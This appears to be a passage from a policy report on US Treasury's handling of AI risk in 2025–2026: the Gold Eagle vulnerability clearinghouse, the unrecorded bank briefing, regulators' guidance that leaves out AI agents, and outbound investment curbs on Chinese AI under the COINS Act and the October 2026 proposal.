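Under the voluntary framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose those partners together. The order states that its section on the framework does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of AI models.

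### Gold Eagle

On 14 July the White House announced that the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, was already operating. Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

Gold Eagle receives reports of flaws through a platform the government built with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Staff confirm that each flaw is real and try to keep organizations from duplicating each other's scans and fixes. Engineers from government and industry then decide which flaws are most urgent and work on fixes. At the launch, the administrators were still building a way to tell affected companies about flaws without leaks. Preventing leaks is critical because a list of unfixed flaws would be very valuable to an attacker.

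Officials planned to use Mythos in the search, which conflicted with other government policies toward Anthropic. The department Gold Eagle belongs to had announced in March that it was ending its own use of Anthropic's products. In June, the administration had also forced Anthropic to take Mythos offline over security worries, along with Claude Fable 5, its counterpart for general users. It relaxed the order weeks later.

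The clearinghouse cannot order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. In August, experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) said the government's promises were overblown, though they thought the program could help organizations decide what to fix first. That would help when AI can find thousands of flaws at once. A small bank would still have to wait for its software supplier to write the fix.

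Banks also have a legal reason to hesitate. Pape reported in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026) that a cybersecurity lawyer warned that telling Gold Eagle about flaws could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The program relies on a 2015 law that gives companies some protection when they share information about cyber threats. When the program launched, the law was due to expire in September, and a senior White House official said that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

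Senator Elizabeth Warren had already argued in a letter to Bessent that the administration was weakening the country's defenses through deregulation and cuts at CISA, according to Traders Union's *Warren presses Treasury on financial sector cyber defenses amid AI attack risks*. She wanted stronger supervision of banks and their vendors. At the launch of Gold Eagle, Bessent instead emphasized cooperation, saying in the White House announcement (2026) that Treasury was "working hand in hand with the private sector".

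Treasury later added a Quantum-Readiness Task Force after another executive order on stronger encryption for sensitive data and critical infrastructure. Powerful quantum computers could break much of the encryption that banks now use. FSOC had included this danger in its plans for 2026.

### Private warnings and smaller banks

The April meeting also drew criticism because the government left no written record of it. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, by Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, argued in the Yale Journal on Regulation that this created legal risks for the banks. If a bank suffers a serious attack, shareholders could claim that its board ignored a warning from the country's two most senior financial officials. Investors could ask why the bank had not disclosed the risk, and the Federal Trade Commission could call its security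 unreasonable. The bank would struggle to show what Bessent and Powell had told its chief executive. No court has decided whether such a briefing counts as a warning that a board must act on.

Shah proposed that Treasury, the bank regulators and CISA jointly issue guidance on when officials should call such a meeting and who must attend. After each meeting, officials would send the participants a confidential summary, which each firm would pass to its board's risk committee.

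Officials have good reasons to prefer an unrecorded conversation. Opponents in a lawsuit may obtain written records, and a summary can limit what regulators do in later cases. Shah replied that the banks' lawyers will write their own versions anyway, and that regulators can't correct versions they never see. His argument is strongest for a meeting like this one, where the officials wanted the banks to act on what they heard. During an attack, officials might reasonably make an emergency call first and write the record afterward.

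A written summary alone would not solve unequal access. The five chief executives heard the warning directly, and JPMorgan could use Mythos on its own systems, while thousands of smaller banks had neither advantage. Shah's minimum list of participants includes systemically important financial institutions and major energy and healthcare organizations, but not community banks. The officials could answer that they had to begin with the banks whose failure would do the most damage. Smaller banks also run software made by the Glasswing companies, so they benefit from the fixes. The June order goes further by directing CISA to help community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", but it doesn't guarantee any bank access to a particular model.

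### AI agents and the missing guidance

Banks have begun to consider AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as making payments for a customer. In 2026, for the first time since 2011, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation revised their guidance on how banks should manage the risks of the models they use. The regulators left out generative AI and AI agents because these were "novel and rapidly evolving", and promised a separate request for public comment, according to XPR Media's press release *A Catastrophic Gap Has Been Identified*.

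Agents are still subject to existing law, but the exclusion leaves banks to work out how to test and supervise them. Warner asked Treasury in June who should bear the loss when an agent makes a mistake or falls for a fraud. He also wanted agents to owe a duty of loyalty to the people they act for, as a human fiduciary does. Bank trade groups preferred a lighter approach, and two of them called for voluntary guidance in March, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026).

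Members of both parties raised worries about AI when Bessent testified to the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September, as Williams reported in *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing* (2026). The next day, PYMNTS reported in *Bessent Says US May Discuss AI Risks With China* (2026) that Bessent had told Axios the United States was willing to discuss AI risks with China.

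Later that month, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatened the financial system. They wanted Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies that had left AI agents out of their guidance, as Pape reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). The agencies reasonably argue that detailed rules for a fast-changing technology may soon be out of date, but leaving agents out has a drawback even by Treasury's own reasoning. Banks told Treasury's roundtables that they wanted clearer rules, and a cautious bank may put off a useful system because it can't tell what its examiner will accept.

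## The outbound rule in practice and the proposed ban on investing in Chinese AI (2025 to 2026)

Treasury mostly advises banks on AI, but it can punish Americans who break its Biden-era rules on investing in Chinese AI companies. President Trump's America First Investment Policy, a February 2025 memorandum on investment into and out of the United States, left these outbound rules in force and asked Treasury to consider widening them, including to biotechnology, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

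The memorandum also promised investors from allied countries a faster route into American technology companies, provided they kept their distance from China and other adversaries. A year later, the US Treasury's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) invited comments on one such route. Under the program, CFIUS would collect information about a regular foreign investor in advance so that it could review each new deal more quickly.

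### The first 21 months

Treasury received about 100 notifications in the outbound program's first 21 months, according to its October proposal, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The notifications concerned chip and AI companies and came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, individual investors and entrepreneurs.

That is about 57 notifications a year. Before the rule, PitchBook counted about 106 American deals a year in China's chip, AI and quantum sectors. The gap between the two figures does not measure the rule's effect on American investment, because PitchBook's figure includes deals that would not need a notice. The count of notifications also leaves out prohibited deals that investors gave up, deals they wrongly thought were outside the rule, and deals they hid.

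Treasury looks for unreported deals and issued its first penalty for one in July 2026. In April 2025, a Chinese fund controlled by the American company Amidi had invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. Amidi did not report the deal, and Treasury fined it $200,000 (*Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000*, 2026). Treasury did not announce the fine until 7 October, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026).

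The fine was more than twice the investment and a little over half the maximum that applied to a deal of that size when Treasury issued the rule. Treasury did not explain how it set the amount. Treasury said it found the deal through routine monitoring, according to the Taiwanese news report by 方 (2026), *美國財政部開首筆對中AI投資罰單 投資人未申報遭罰*. The case shows that Treasury can find a small investment made through a foreign fund, but it does not show how many others Treasury has missed.

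### The Manus case

Manus, a startup with Chinese founders, was a harder case. Its AI agent carries out tasks such as research and building websites. In April 2025 the California venture capital firm Benchmark led a funding round of about $75 million for the company. Semafor reported in May that Treasury was examining Benchmark's ties to Manus.

One legal question was whether Manus counted as Chinese. Its parent company was registered in the Cayman Islands, and Manus moved its base to Singapore. The rule also covers companies registered outside China if their principal place of business is in China. The current rule defines that place as where a company's managers run it, so moving the managers can change whether the company is covered.

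It was also unclear whether Manus "developed" AI. Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly approved the deal, reasoning that Manus only built its product on other companies' models. But a Manus co-founder had said that it used Anthropic's Claude and fine-tuned versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If that fine-tuning was a substantial modification, Manus was a developer under the rule. Even then, the AI part of the rule would have applied only if the resulting system passed a compute threshold or had one of the listed uses.

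Treasury had worried about American money and expertise reaching a Chinese company. After Manus moved to Singapore, Treasury struggled to justify its review, according to the research firm Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026). In December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy Manus. The Chinese government was worried about the company's technology leaving China, and in January its Ministry of Commerce said it would review the sale.

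### The COINS Act

Congress wrote the outbound program into law with the COINS Act, part of the annual defense bill that Trump signed on 18 December 2025. Until then the program had depended on an executive order, which any president could have revoked. The Act kept most of the existing system, including the two tiers. The law firm Covington (2025) found that the Act's definition of a covered transaction was essentially the same as the one in Treasury's rule.

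According to the law firm Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025), the Act added Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries of concern, along with Venezuela for as long as the Maduro regime lasted. It also added supercomputing and hypersonic systems (weapons and vehicles that travel at more than five times the speed of sound) to the technologies covered.

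Congress left many important choices to the Treasury Secretary. According to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), he decides which technologies in each sector require a notice and which fall under a ban, and he can add technologies after consulting congressional committees and the public. He also sets the value below which the rules don't cover a deal. *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the Act lets Treasury define when a foreign person has "direction" or "control" of a company.

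Some provisions respond to complaints about the 2024 rule. Treasury had refused to publish a list of covered companies, but the Act allows it to create a public database, which need not be complete. Treasury must also set up a procedure for investors to request advisory opinions on how the rules apply. In *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026), the law firm Skadden expected those opinions to be narrow and limited.

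A lack of money and staff may also weaken enforcement. Congress authorized up to $150 million for the program, but Skadden reported that the administration had requested less than $10 million, with authority to hire seven people. Under the Act, Treasury must also look for deals that investors have not reported, which is slow work when the evidence is in private contracts and foreign company records.

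Treasury has until 13 March 2027, 450 days after the Act was signed, to issue final rules. The current rule remains in force until new ones replace it.

### The October 2026 proposal

Treasury released its proposed rules on 22 October 2026, and they appeared in the Federal Register four days later. The comment period closes on 7 December. The proposal would ban American investment in any covered foreign person that develops a "super intelligence system", or SI system.

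An executive order of 29 September renamed AI "super intelligence" (SI), and Treasury adopted the term, as Stan (2026) reported in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*. Despite the name, an SI system does not have to be smarter than people. Rhodium Group described the definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial and humanoid robots, autonomous vehicles and drones.

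The proposal drops the tests of training compute and intended use. It would bar Americans from buying a private stake in a Chinese startup that trains a small model to read X-rays, which the AI part of the current rule may not cover. It would also ban private investments in DeepSeek, which needed only a notice, judging by the compute used to train its V3 model.

The COINS Act lets the Secretary sort AI systems into notifiable and prohibited technologies. Treasury chose to prohibit investment in developers of all of them, which Congress did not require. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) called the AI provisions significantly more restrictive than the current ones. Wiley described the overall changes to covered technologies and countries as "modest", though it counted the AI restrictions among the most significant.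 For an investor in private Chinese AI companies, WilmerHale's description is more accurate.

| | Current rule | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI developers | Ban, notice or no restriction, depending on use and training compute | Ban if the company develops any SI system |
| Countries of concern | China, with Hong Kong and Macau | Also Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia |
| Control | Companies at least half owned by persons of a country of concern | Also companies whose management such a person can direct |
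| Place of business | Where managers run the company | Also where its main activities take place |
| American executives at foreign firms | Must not direct prohibited deals | Must also report notifiable deals they knowingly direct |
| Blacklists that turn a notice into a ban | Several, including the Entity List | Also the Pentagon's 1260H list and a planned biotechnology list |

The proposed definition of a country of concern still mentions Venezuela under Maduro, but Stan reported that Venezuela does not currently meet it, according to Treasury's fact sheet.

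#### Control and location

The new tests of control and location would close much of the gap that Manus exposed. A Singapore company whose Chinese founder owns 20 percent of it could fall under the rule if a contract lets him direct its management. A company with a large engineering office in Beijing could also fall under the rule if its main business takes place there. Rhodium Group thought the wider place-of-business test was probably meant to prevent another case like Manus, and expected the changes to cover many Chinese biotechnology companies registered in the Cayman Islands.

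Under these tests, a fund would no longer have to estimate how many operations a company used to train its model, because almost any AI development would be enough. But it would have to find out who can direct the company, and the contracts that determine this may be harder to obtain than a list of shareholders.

#### American executives and the 1260H list

The proposal would make American executives at foreign firms report notifiable deals that they knowingly direct, even if their employer has no duty to report. The law firm Steptoe traced this requirement to the COINS Act, which extended "knowingly directing" to notifiable transactions. The requirement would matter little for AI investments, because the deals would be illegal and the executive would have to step aside, but more for chips, where Treasury would keep a notifiable tier.

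The same is true of the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it considers Chinese military companies. An otherwise notifiable investment in a company would become illegal if the company or one of its affiliates were on the list. Investing in an AI developer would already be illegal, but the list could also block an investment in a company that makes only ordinary chips.

The proposal's chip provisions would also ban investment in companies that make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data quickly to AI processors, or optical components for AI data centers. The proposal would ban investment in a wide range of biotechnology as well, from drug compounds and biofuels to brain-computer interfaces.

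#### The $50,000 exception

The Associated Press story *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports that the rule would apply only to investments of more than $50,000. Radar Digital's more detailed *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (2026) contradicts this. It says the exception would remove only the duty to notify, and only if an investor's transactions total no more than $50,000 over the previous 12 months. Prohibited investments would remain illegal whatever their size.

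If Radar Digital is right, the exception would not help someone investing in a Chinese AI developer, because the ban would cover even a $10,000 stake. An investor who relied on the Associated Press's version could then break the law.

The proposed rules would keep the exceptions for certain publicly traded shares and investment funds. Americans could still invest in large listed Chinese companies that develop AI, if they met the conditions and no other restriction applied. The rules would not apply to past deals.

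### The arguments over a ban

Rhodium Group attributed the end of the compute thresholds to a recognition that AI is changing too fast for a single benchmark to identify advanced models. DeepSeek-V3's strong results on modest compute support that view.

Treasury could have fixed the outdated thresholds without banning all investment in Chinese AI. It could have lowered the thresholds, tested what models can do, or required a notice for every AI investment and prohibited the most worrying ones. The argument about speed also does not explain why Treasury would drop the test of intended use. That test can fail because a Chinese company could describe a system for tracking crowds as a tool for shopping centers, and an American investor might have no way to check. A flat ban avoids this problem, but it also blocks investments in companies whose products have no evident military value.

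The ban would also mean that Treasury learns less about AI deals, because it would receive few notices about them, mostly from investors who discover too late that they have broken the rule. The notices were the remedy for the poor monitoring that CSET had pointed out, and Treasury has been receiving them for less than two years.

Chinese officials also object to the proposal's breadth. The Ministry of Commerce called it discriminatory and said it stretched the idea of national security too far, as 闫 (2026) reported in *China voices firm opposition to US proposal to expand outbound investment curbs*. The ministry said the proposal contradicted an understanding between the two countries' leaders, and it reserved the right to respond. China has an obvious interest in keeping foreign investment, and Rhodium Group noted that China is building up its own outbound restrictions. But Treasury still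 has to consider China's threat to retaliate, because American companies depend on Chinese supplies such as rare earth minerals.

*Proposed US investment curbs slammed* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily, quotes business leaders and market watchers who said the restrictions would not weaken China's market and would benefit neither country. The claim about China's market is plausible in terms of funding, since Chinese AI companies raise most of their money at home. If an American fund drops out of a popular funding round, another investor can often replace it.

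Investors from allied countries could also replace American ones. Rhodium Group reported that Treasury was concerned about this in biotechnology, where European drug companies could use Chinese discoveries that their American rivals could not. Rhodium expected the administration to press trading partners for similar controls, perhaps through trade agreements. The COINS Act encourages federal agencies to work with allies on outbound programs, and Skadden noted that the European Union began considering one in 2025. Until allies act, an American ban may affect who owns shares in a Chinese AI company more than how much money it has.

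Supporters of the ban reply that investors provide more than money. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press that capital can speed up military technology just as surely as technology transfers can. He also thought the rule would show markets that the government was watching where American money goes and what it helps build. Bessent justified the rules by saying they would stop adversaries from using American investment to develop technologies that threaten national security.

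The Amidi case illustrates the argument about expertise. Amidi's $92,478 investment would not pay for much robotics research, but Amidi is the parent of Plug and Play, which introduces startups to large companies and other investors. Such introductions could be worth more to Noematrix than the money, though no one has shown that they were. Treasury penalized Amidi for failing to report the deal and did not accuse Noematrix of wrongdoing.

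Like the current rule, the ban would generally deny American expertise to Chinese companies only when it comes with an investment. The case for the ban is therefore strongest for investors who would help a company only if they owned part of it, such as venture capital firms, which earn their returns from their shares. It is weaker for consultants, who charge a fee, and for passive investors, who may offer no advice.

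Lawyers who advise investors have focused on the practical burden. Jason Chipman of WilmerHale told the Associated Press that companies would need more substantial compliance programs. Ryan Majerus, a former trade official now at the law firm King & Spalding, expected a long process that would lead to stricter enforcement. A large fund can afford lawyers to trace who controls a startup in Singapore or the Cayman Islands, but a small investor may avoid any company with Chinese founders, including some the rule does not cover.
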